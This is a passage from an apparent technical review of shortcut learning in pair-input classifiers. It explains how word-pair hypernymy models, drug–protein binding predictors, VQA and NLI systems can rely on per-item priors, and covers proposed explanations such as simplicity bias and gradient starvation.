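Some vectors do keep information about the partner word. Roller and Erk use grammatical contexts, so their vector for "vehicle" includes the context "such as ship". A model could check whether the vector for y contains "such as" followed by x, or by something like x. But an additive classifier applies the same weights to every pair, so "such as ship" raises the score for "vehicle" whether x is "ship" or "rifle". Roller and Erk therefore describe what the classifier learns as an aggregate sign of category words, not a true Hearst pattern, and they agree with Levy and colleagues that it doesn't relate the two words.

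### What a lexical split leaves in place

Regions and contexts are largely two descriptions of the same weights. The weights define a direction, the words far enough along it form the region, and the contexts near it suggest why those words are there. The explanations differ mainly in which words the prior covers. A memorised prior covers only the training words, one based on nearby vectors extends from "device" to "appliance", and one based on phrases like "such as" could extend to "ideology" as well. Training on one subject, such as animals, and testing on another, such as tools, would help to separate the last two explanations. Neither Shwartz and colleagues nor Roller and Erk did this.

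Under a lexical split, the classifier can't rely on memorised words, but it can still accept (rifle, animal) because "animal" looks like a category word. That is how Levy and colleagues could find such high match errors with this split.

Gupta and colleagues show the same limit in a different way. They kept every test word out of training and varied only the kind of false pair, using the same kind for training and testing. Half of the pairs were true, so labelling every pair true gives an F1 of 0.67.

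| False pairs | Example | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | (city, Mumbai) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two entities | (Mumbai, Vicksburg) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wrong category, any subject | (Mumbai, statesman) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong category, same subject | (Mumbai, residential area) | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In the first two rows, a classifier only needs to tell names from category words, and the linear classifier does this almost perfectly for words it has never seen. Names and common nouns differ in grammar, so telling them apart is probably easier than telling "dog" from "animal". In the last two rows, every pair has a name as x and a category as y, and the linear classifier does little better than guessing. The network compares the two words to some extent, but much less successfully when the wrong category is close to the right one.

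Researchers still use such splits. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) divides its data by the base forms of words, so that "dog" and "dogs" can't end up on different sides, and discards pairs with one word on each side. This guards against memorised words, but a test also needs suitable false pairs to expose the shortcut. Gupta and colleagues built one test with equal numbers of true pairs, reversed pairs, pairs of names, and names paired with a wrong category from the same subject. A rule that accepts any name followed by any category would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on this test, giving an F1 of 0.67. Their network with two hidden layers had an F1 of 0.63 when given the two words' vectors joined together and 0.67 when given the difference between them.

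## Why does training settle on the per-word prior?

A linear classifier that scores the two words separately can't represent whether they belong together, so it can do little except rely on per-word priors. Levy and colleagues' quadratic classifiers, Santus and colleagues' random forest and Shwartz and Dagan's network could compare the words, but they still relied heavily on single words. Research on image classifiers and artificial data offers several explanations, most of which concern how easily training finds one rule rather than another.

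### Which tests does each rule pass?

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training data. Some of those also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new data from the same source. Fewer still also pass an out-of-distribution test, whose data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test, while the intended rule passes both.

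Their demonstration uses small images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A three-layer network did very well on new images of this kind, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all fit the training images, so the images didn't determine which rule the network was meant to learn.

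BLESS has the same problem. It contains almost no pairs for which "y is a category word" and "x belongs under y" give different answers. Here is how four rules would do on tests made from it:

| Rule | Random split | Lexical split | Switched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store each training pair as a whole | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Store a score for each y | works | no answer | fails |
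| Accept any y that resembles known category words | works | partly works | fails |
| Accept the pair if x belongs under y | works | works | works |

The rule in the first row fits only the training data. The next two rules are shortcuts, but exposing them takes different tests. A lexical split is already a mild distribution shift.

The star and moon example also shows that a rule's simplicity depends on how the input presents the information. The network receives each pixel separately, so it can compute the location rule as a weighted sum, adding the white pixels in two corners and subtracting those in the other two. This works even though neither "left or right" nor "top or bottom" predicts the label alone. With word vectors, a weighted sum can score y but can't match it with x.

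### Is the relation missing from the input?

A classifier can end up with the per-word prior either because the input lacks the information needed to match x with y, or because the classifier doesn't learn to use that information when it is there.

Weeds and colleagues' random vectors contained no information about meaning. Pattern contexts like "animals such as" also lack information, because they don't show which two words occurred together. No change to the training method can recover the missing information in either case.

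Other results suggest that real word vectors contain at least some information about how two words are related. Plain cosine similarity did well on LEDS, and Gupta and colleagues' network could reject many wrong categories for new names. The network did much worse when the wrong category came from the same subject. The vectors may lack the finer distinctions, or the network may have failed to learn them, and the experiment can't show which.

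The best evidence that training leaves available information unused comes from Santus and colleagues' random forest. It accepted many switched pairs even though its input included the overlap between the two words' contexts. After training on switched pairs, it accepted fewer, with the same kind of input. This isn't conclusive, because adding false pairs also lowers the words' priors, which could make a model accept fewer pairs without comparing the two words.

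An experiment with images shows the same thing more clearly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, took photographs in ten classes and changed one pixel in each training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A standard image network trained on these pictures classified only 15.6% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 94% after training on unmodified ones. The objects were still visible in the changed pictures, so the network could have learned to recognise them.

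Wu and colleagues then moved the planted pixels between images, much as other researchers had switched categories between word pairs. The network gave 72% of the resulting images the class associated with their planted pixel.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data so that they knew exactly how complex each rule was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 needed four thresholds, because the classes alternated across five bands of values.

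Shah and colleagues tested which input numbers a trained network used by replacing some of them with values from other examples. Replacing the simple number reduced its accuracy to chance, while replacing all 49 others had no effect on its answers. Networks trained without the simple number reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough data and capacity to learn the complex rules.

The researchers found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones above trucks. Several large image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

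Another of their experiments is more relevant to word pairs because its simple number, like most per-word priors, was an imperfect predictor. It could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex number could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple number alone, and this bias lowered their test score to about 95% even without a distribution shift.

The comparison with word pairs is loose, since Shah and colleagues' complex features were bands on a single scale, not a match between two items. There is also disagreement about the cause. Many researchers blame gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points out that studies of untrained networks can explain the bias by architecture alone. It also reports that a common component of networks,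 the ReLU function, seems critical. (A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.)

Neither explanation applies to Santus and colleagues' random forest, which uses no gradient descent and no ReLUs. But decision trees have a similar weakness. They usually choose one feature at a time, by how well it divides the data at that step, so they can easily miss features that are useful only in combination.

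### How an easy feature removes the error signal

Gradient starvation is a more detailed account of what happens during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification.

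Let m be the margin of a training pair: its score if the pair is true, and minus its score if it is false. A large positive margin means a confident right answer. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the strength with which the pair pulls on the score is the slope of that loss, 1 / (1 + eᵐ):

| Margin | Pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

Suppose "animal" is the y of 100 training pairs, all of them true. At the start, each pair pulls the score for "animal" upwards with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50, so the score rises quickly. By the time it reaches 4, the total pull has fallen to about 1.8. The same pairs could also have taught the model that dogs and animals share contexts, but they now provide only a weak signal for learning this.

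If 10 of the 100 pairs are false instead, the score for "animal" settles near 2.2, which gives the correct probability of 0.90. Each of the 90 true pairs pulls the score up with a force of 0.1, and each of the 10 false pairs pulls it down with a force of 0.9, so the two totals of 9 cancel out. But for a feature that is positive in the true pairs and negative in the false ones, the totals add up to 18, more than a third of the original 50. Starvation should therefore be severe for words with a prior near 1 and only partial for words with a prior around 0.90.

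Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect for very wide networks with two classes and two features. In that setting, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also showed the effect with two groups of points in a plane. When the groups interlocked slightly, a network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary between them. When a small shift let a straight line separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even after longer training.

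The researchers tested this mechanism by adding a penalty on large scores, which keeps margins small and so preserves the error signal. The model had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, so gender was an easy shortcut. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% on the worst group. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6%, but accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%. This is good evidence that losing the error signal matters, although the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

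### Predictive features and easy ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that the earlier work often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features and controlled how often each agreed with the label and how large its signal was in the input. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut agreed equally often or less, but its signal was larger, in some tests by a factor of 64. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they calculated how much and counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

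When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on that feature even if it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

In the word-pair results, linear classifiers relied on y at least as much as networks did. This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding, but their linear models could represent both features. A linear word-pair classifier can't represent the match, so it relies on y because of its form, not because training favored y over another usable feature.

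For networks and quadratic classifiers, the per-word prior is probably much more available, meaning easier to extract from the input, than the match between the words. Scoring y alone takes one weight per entry of its vector, while matching x and y can involve every product of an entry of x with an entry of y. This argument is indirect because Hermann and colleagues tested artificial data and images, not word pairs.

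Later work suggests that the two properties are harder to separate than this account implies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as it agreed more often with the true label. The relative influence of the two properties also depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared simple feed-forward networks with transformers, the architecture of most language models, on features defined by whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers were less affected when a feature was unreliable, but more affected when it involved more bits and was therefore harder to extract.

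### A shortcut beside a matching rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies the closest theoretical model of the word-pair problem. Each example has many entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. For word pairs, the first two entries could be the subject areas of x and y, and the third could be whether y is a typical category word.

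In an analysis of a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on small batches of new examples, the shortcut grows first, and exponentially fast. The examples that the shortcut classifies correctly then have large margins, which slows further learning and suppresses the matching rule, much as gradient starvation would predict.

Their theorem covers the case where λ shrinks towards zero as the number of entries grows. After roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn the matching rule if there were no shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. If λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the matching rule too. It keeps the shortcut and handles the two in separate groups of units.

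This fits the word-pair results fairly well. On BLESS, where y alone almost always predicts the right label, adding more information didn't improve results. On ROOT09, where switched pairs often make y misleading, Vu and Shwartz's non-linear classifiers did much better with both words. However, the theorem doesn't determine which case applies to a particular dataset, because it describes a limit and not a fixed share of exceptions.

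*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that, under a stated condition, a simplified network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature early in training. Neither result rules out a different outcome after much longer training.

### Does more data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of rule by the length of a description. Imagine sending someone the labels of N training pairs in as few bits as possible. The message must first describe a rule and then correct its mistakes:

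total cost = bits for the rule + N × bits per label for what the rule gets wrong

A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe than a complex one, but more bits to encode each label. The complex rule is therefore the better choice only when the number of labels, N, is large enough that the bits it saves on labels outweigh its longer description.

Suppose that a matching rule takes 5,000 bits more to describe than a set of per-word priors, and predicts every label. The 5,000 is invented, but the rest follows from the formula:

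| Share of labels that y predicts | Bits per label left over | Pairs needed before matching pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 10,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 61,900 |
| 1.00 | 0 | never |

Levy and colleagues' largest dataset had fewer than 15,000 pairs. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits and reported that networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

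Geirhos and colleagues had observed that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset simply gets bigger. The two claims are compatible because more pairs from the same source help only if the shortcut makes mistakes on them, as the last row of the table shows. Marty and colleagues also predict that very large datasets can have the opposite effect, because learning complicated cues specific to the source then becomes worthwhile.

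### Is a valid prior a shortcut?

A classifier that uses the prior is arguably doing nothing wrong. If 90% of the pairs with "animal" are true, even an ideal classifier takes this into account. The same argument applies to some standard demonstrations of shortcut learning. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high ones, with a colour that agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore the better predictor on the training data, although the networks scored 23.7% on a test set where it usually indicated the wrong label.

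A per-word prior is correct only for data with the same mix of pairs as the training data, and it is a mistake to assume that later data will have that mix. The high priors in BLESS come from how its false pairs were chosen. If every BLESS noun were paired with every category word, only about 5% of the pairs would be listed as true. Even for "animal", the share could hardly exceed half, since only half of the nouns are living things.

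A classifier can also use a prior without relying on it alone. Suppose the prior odds that a pair containing "animal" is true are 9 to 1, and a comparison of the words shows that a pair like (rifle, animal) is 50 times as common among false pairs as among true ones. The combined odds are 9/50, a probability of about 0.15, so the classifier rejects the pair. Pezeshki and colleagues make this point with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Following the arrows does no harm in itself, but once a network has learned to follow them, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

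The objection also doesn't account for every result. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time instead of others that were always right, which was suboptimal even on test data that matched the training data. Hermann and colleagues subtracted the reliance that correct statistics would justify and still found a bias.

Whether a valid prior counts as a shortcut depends partly on the definition, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified one. By the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, the same rule can be harmless in one use and a shortcut in another. The prior is useful information for a program that sorts pairs drawn in the same way as BLESS, but it is a shortcut for a program that builds a taxonomy.

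### Should "animal" predict anything?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, so with two labels each word's prior should be exactly 0.5. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

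They also model how such priors arise. Suppose someone collects examples from a balanced source but discards a share r of the negative examples that contain a certain word. The word's prior becomes 1 / (2 − r). Discarding 89% of the negative examples with "animal" would raise its prior from 0.50 to 0.90, and collecting more examples in the same way would not change it.

More data does make a weak bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure how far a word's observed prior p̂ lies from the expected p₀, relative to chance variation over n examples:

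z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

With p₀ = 0.5, a prior of 0.90 over 100 pairs gives z = 8, well above the threshold of about 5 for testing 28,000 words at once with a strict correction. A prior of 0.60 gives z = 2 over 100 pairs, but z = 6.3 over 1,000.

The argument doesn't describe language correctly in the case of "animal", because part of that word's prior comes from its meaning. Far more nouns name animals than name alligators, so a pair with "animal" as y is more likely to be true than one with "alligator", and someone who understands both words perfectly should expect this. The high value in BLESS depends instead on which false pairs the dataset's makers included.

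The argument works well as a rule for building tests when the word is "animal", because a test can include as many false pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (hammer, animal), as true ones. It works less well for "entity", because almost everything is an entity and there are hardly any false pairs to include. Gardner and colleagues allow for such cases. For example, they say that in English a phrase with "of" can almost never attach to the verb "have", and they don't count this as a flaw in the data.

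Gardner and colleagues also concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. For word pairs, the similarity between the two words' vectors might be another feature to control.

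## Do other tasks with two inputs fail in the same way?

Models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein fail in almost the same way as word-pair classifiers. Some proteins bind in most of their recorded tests and others in few, so a model can score well by learning how often each protein binds, without assessing whether the drug fits it. Models that answer questions about pictures, or judge whether one sentence follows from another, can also score well using only one of their two inputs, but many of the cues they use are less like per-word priors.

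### Drugs and proteins that usually bind

Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, examined DeepPurpose, a deep-learning system that predicts whether a protein will bind to a small molecule, or ligand. They calculated a degree ratio for each protein and each ligand in the training data:

degree ratio = number of pairs that bind / number of pairs on record

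The degree ratio has the same formula as the per-word prior. A ligand with one positive and two negative pairs, for example, has a degree ratio of 0.33. Most ratios were 0 or 1, because 92% of the 10,416 ligands and 52% of the 1,391 proteins had only negative or only positive pairs. Many items had very few pairs, so chance explains some of this, but the proteins with the most pairs also tended to bind more strongly. DeepPurpose's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the proteins' degree ratios.

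Chatterjee and colleagues compared DeepPurpose with a baseline that ignored chemistry and used only the number of positive and negative pairs on record for each item. Both models had an AUROC of 0.86, meaning that each had an 86% chance of ranking a random true pair above a random false one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

They also randomly shuffled the structures among the proteins and among the ligands, while keeping each item's labels. DeepPurpose's AUROC fell only to 0.84. Weeds and colleagues had found much the same when they replaced word vectors with random numbers. In both cases, the input served mainly to identify the item.

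### Seen and unseen items

Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, had already warned that scores on such tasks depend on which items a model has seen. They studied models that predict whether two proteins interact, and sorted test pairs into three classes:

- C1: both proteins occur in the training data.
- C2: only one of them does.
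- C3: neither does.

A lexical split of word pairs tests only C3, and the mixed pairs that Levy and colleagues discarded are C2. Park and Marcotte found that C1 made up over 99% of the test sets from ordinary random splits, but only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins. C2 made up 49.2% of those possible pairs and C3 31.6%. One would expect these proportions if reliable interaction data covered about 44% of human proteins, since 0.44² is about 0.19.

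All seven methods that Park and Marcotte tested performed differently on the three classes. A later method, described in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, had an AUROC of 0.82 on C1 pairs from Park and Marcotte's yeast data, 0.62 on C2 and 0.61 on C3. Nearly all of this drop came from replacing one protein seen in training with a new one.

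Chatterjee and colleagues made a similar comparison for binding:

| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Baseline without chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Both items seen | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, seen ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both items new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The baseline performs at chance when both items are new, because it has no record of either. DeepPurpose did somewhat better, but its score varied by about 0.07 between parts of the data, so it may have learned only a little chemistry that applies to new items. MolTrans, a newer model with a more detailed representation of molecules, fell from 0.95 to 0.57.

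### Re-pairing the training data

Like a lexical split, a test on new items doesn't show whether a model would accept the wrong partner for an item it saw in training. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) came closer to testing this by re-pairing the proteins in the training data. They studied six deep-learning methods that predict protein interactions from amino-acid sequences. Papers on such methods typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99%.

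Bernett and colleagues randomly rewired the true training pairs, giving each protein the wrong partners but about the same number of them. They left the test pairs unchanged. For words, this would mean training a classifier on (dog, weapon) and (rifle, animal) as true pairs, then testing it on (dog, animal). A classifier that learns to match words should do badly on this test, while one that learns per-word priors should do almost as well as if it had been trained on the original pairs.

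The protein models' accuracy fell only slightly overall, and the best result was still 97%. That result comes from datasets where the shortcut was unusually strong, because their makers drew the false pairs evenly from all proteins, while the true pairs were concentrated on a few proteins with many partners. In one of these datasets, 87% of the true test pairs and 86% of the false ones included a protein whose training pairs were nearly all true or nearly all false. A model that classified all of those test pairs correctly and guessed the rest would average about 93% (86.5% plus half of the remaining 13.5%).

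This explanation doesn't account for the results of SPRINT, a simpler program that looks for similar stretches of sequence. SPRINT doesn't use the number of partners, yet it also did well on large datasets after the rewiring. Bernett and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, so the rewired data may have contained another cue.

New proteins can also resemble familiar ones, much as "appliance" resembles "device". Bernett and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which no two parts of the data shared similar proteins, and balanced how often each protein appeared in true and false pairs. The best method got 56% of the pairs right. The low accuracy could also mean that the task is too hard for these models, so the rewiring experiment is better evidence that they had used the shortcut.

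### Giving each item a balanced record

Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested the closest equivalent of the classifier that sees only y. Their baseline scored each drug–protein pair by the degree ratio of one item, such as the protein, and ignored the other. It did about as well as leading models on an ordinary test.

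They then chose test pairs so that each drug and each protein had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. To measure the balance for an item with degree ratio r, they used its entropy:

H = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

This is 1 when r is 0.5, about 0.47 when r is 0.9, and 0 when all the labels are the same. On the balanced test, the baselines' performance fell close to chance. The performance of MIDTI, a leading model that had seemed much more sophisticated, also fell sharply.

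The advantage of this test is that it can include familiar items. Some models take the network of known interactions as input and have little data on an item with no known partners, so testing them on C3 pairs isn't very informative.

The drug–protein dataset records no negative results, so Ahmadian and colleagues treated every unrecorded pair as false. A drug's ratio may therefore partly reflect how much researchers have studied it. But they found the same pattern in five datasets of viruses and the bacteria they infect, where experiments had confirmed the negatives. It also appeared, less strongly, in a task whose three inputs were two drugs and a type of cell.

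As with "animal", the prior can be real information, since some proteins do bind to many drugs. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend using the balanced test alongside the ordinary one. But a model that relies on the prior will tend to miss the few drugs that bind to a protein with hardly any known partners, and those may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

### Answering questions without the picture

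In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question such as "What color is the dog?" *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that usually answered "white" to questions about color and "2" to questions that began "how many".

One dataset, VQA v2, was designed to prevent this by matching each question with two similar pictures that need different answers. A model that sees only the question has to give both pictures the same answer, so in principle it can get only about half of them right. A question-only model still scored 43%.

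Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data into a new version, VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, so "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group and those with the answer "black" formed another. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. A model might therefore see many white objects in training but have to answer "black" in the test. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in training.

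These are the scores of models trained and tested on each version, in per cent:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Neural module network | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling | 59.7 | 36.3 |

The last three models use the picture, and each lost more than 20 points. The rule in the first row would score 0 on VQA-CP if the people who supplied the answers had always agreed.

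VQA-CP is harsher than a balanced test because it reverses the answer frequencies instead of evening them out. The best model scored 41% on yes-or-no questions, which is below chance, compared with 78% on VQA v2. The equivalent for word pairs would be a test where every pair with "animal" is false. Even a model that combined the picture with a sensible prior would lose accuracy on a test like VQA-CP, so the drop overstates how often the models ignored the picture. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, the best model fell only from 52% to 41%, so it was clearly using the picture there.

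Question answering closely resembles word-pair classification because the opening words of a question recur across many examples, as "animal" does, and each opening has its own distribution of answers. The main difference is that there are many possible answers instead of two.

### The same cues in newer picture and video tests

Some newer tests contain priors for single objects. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked at questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. In one benchmark, CV-Bench, 64 of these questions involved books, and "books" was the right answer to 60. Another 42 involved a bookcase, which was never the right answer. VSI-Bench, which asks about videos, had a broader prior, with "2" being the right answer to over half of the counting questions.

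To measure how much a model could gain from such patterns, Brown and colleagues split each benchmark into five parts. They trained a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until it had answered every question. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 24.7 before training to 42.7, and on CV-Bench from 47.3 to 60.3.

On MMMU, a benchmark that requires specialist knowledge, the same training made almost no difference. Yet GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Brown and colleagues conclude that this success came mostly from general knowledge. For instance, a model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are can estimate the height of one without seeing it. So a high score without the picture doesn't always mean the data is skewed.

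They also made a version of VSI-Bench without the most predictable questions, which were 54% of the total. On this version, the score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The benefit from the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the benefit at 12.4 points on average.

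Text accounts for less of the score in a newer test of models that take in text, pictures and sound. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that these models scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing when given only the text, and about 45 to 55 points above it when given all the inputs.

Re-pairing inputs can itself create a cue that a model can use from one input alone. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether models recognise when a question can't be answered from a picture. In one such test, the unanswerable examples were questions matched with random pictures from other sources. A classifier given only the pictures identified these examples with an AUROC of 0.84. Random word pairs have the same weakness if they seldom contain a category word.

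### Cues in the second sentence

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). To create SNLI, a dataset of more than 500,000 pairs, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each one.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

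Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same idea with a neural network on ten datasets. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and gained nothing on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on a dataset about the roles of people and things in events. The second score was six points above the best published result for a model given both sentences.

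Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word occurred with each of the three labels, which is the per-word prior. Among the SNLI hypotheses they counted, all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". The workers had apparently found that they could contradict most captions about an activity by writing that the person was asleep. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

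"Animal" appears here too, as a sign of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers replaced specific words in the captions, like "dog", with more general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors."

But the likeness to word pairs is looser than these counts suggest. A hypothesis has several words, so the classifier has to combine their cues, and some cues don't belong to any word:

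- Length: about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.
- Grammar: the makers of one dataset created false pairs by replacing a word in the premise, which produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their model had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The first group was 88% grammatical and the second 20%.

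Switched pairs also have no simple equivalent here. Replacing "weapon" with "animal" in (rifle, weapon) makes the pair false, but pairing "A man is sleeping" with a different caption might make it neutral or a contradiction, and someone would have to decide which.

Gururangan and colleagues instead divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop is large, but a model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored 0% on the hard pairs. The model must therefore have used the premise, or at least cues that the simpler classifier missed. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as unclear labels.

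Newer models show a smaller drop. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested models on samples of nearly 300 hypotheses from each group. RoBERTa, a language model trained further on inference data, fell from 98.9% on the easy sample to 83.1% on the hard one, and GPT-4o fell from 96.3% to 85.6%.

They then replaced every premise with "Something is happening", which gives almost no information about whether the hypothesis is true. RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses, compared with 28.1% of the hard ones. Ignatev and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-4o working from text.

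The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns of wording.

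### Comparing the inputs badly

A model can also use both sentences and still take a shortcut, for example by predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs but only 0.2% of its other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments.

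A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this shortcut, because it never sees the premise. As Brown and colleagues note about picture tests, no test that leaves out an input can find a cue that involves it. Removing cues found in a single input may even strengthen the overlap cue. When Ignatev and colleagues ranked hypotheses only by the words and phrases they shared with the premise, they got 39.1% right on the easy sample and 44.6% on the hard one.

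Testing for this shortcut requires pairs with equal word overlap but different labels. Ignatev and colleagues wrote 100 premises like "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and paired each with a true hypothesis, "The girl laughs", and a false one, "The dog laughs". Both hypotheses repeat the same number of words from the premise, but only the false one appears in the premise as a continuous phrase. RoBERTa got 65.5% of these pairs right, where guessing would give 50%.

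Another of their methods shows why both kinds of test are necessary. It turned each premise into a picture, then measured how similar the picture was to each hypothesis. Its accuracy fell only from 70.3% on the easy samples to 69.1% on the hard ones, so it seemed nearly free of hypothesis cues. But it scored only 56% on the overlap test. It appears to have checked whether the picture contained a girl, a dog and laughter, but not who was laughing.

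Cosine similarity has the same weakness with word pairs because it ignores their order. Reversed pairs show this, as "The dog laughs" does for sentences.

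## What reduces the reliance on per-word priors?

A classifier learns to accept (rifle, animal) because most of its training pairs with "animal" are true. The simplest remedy is to add false pairs that contain "animal". Researchers have also built a comparison of the two words into the classifier, given it text in which both words occur, and changed how it trains. With a good remedy, the classifier accepts a smaller share of switched pairs like (rifle, animal) and still accepts most true pairs, but few studies measured both.

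### Adding switched pairs to the training data

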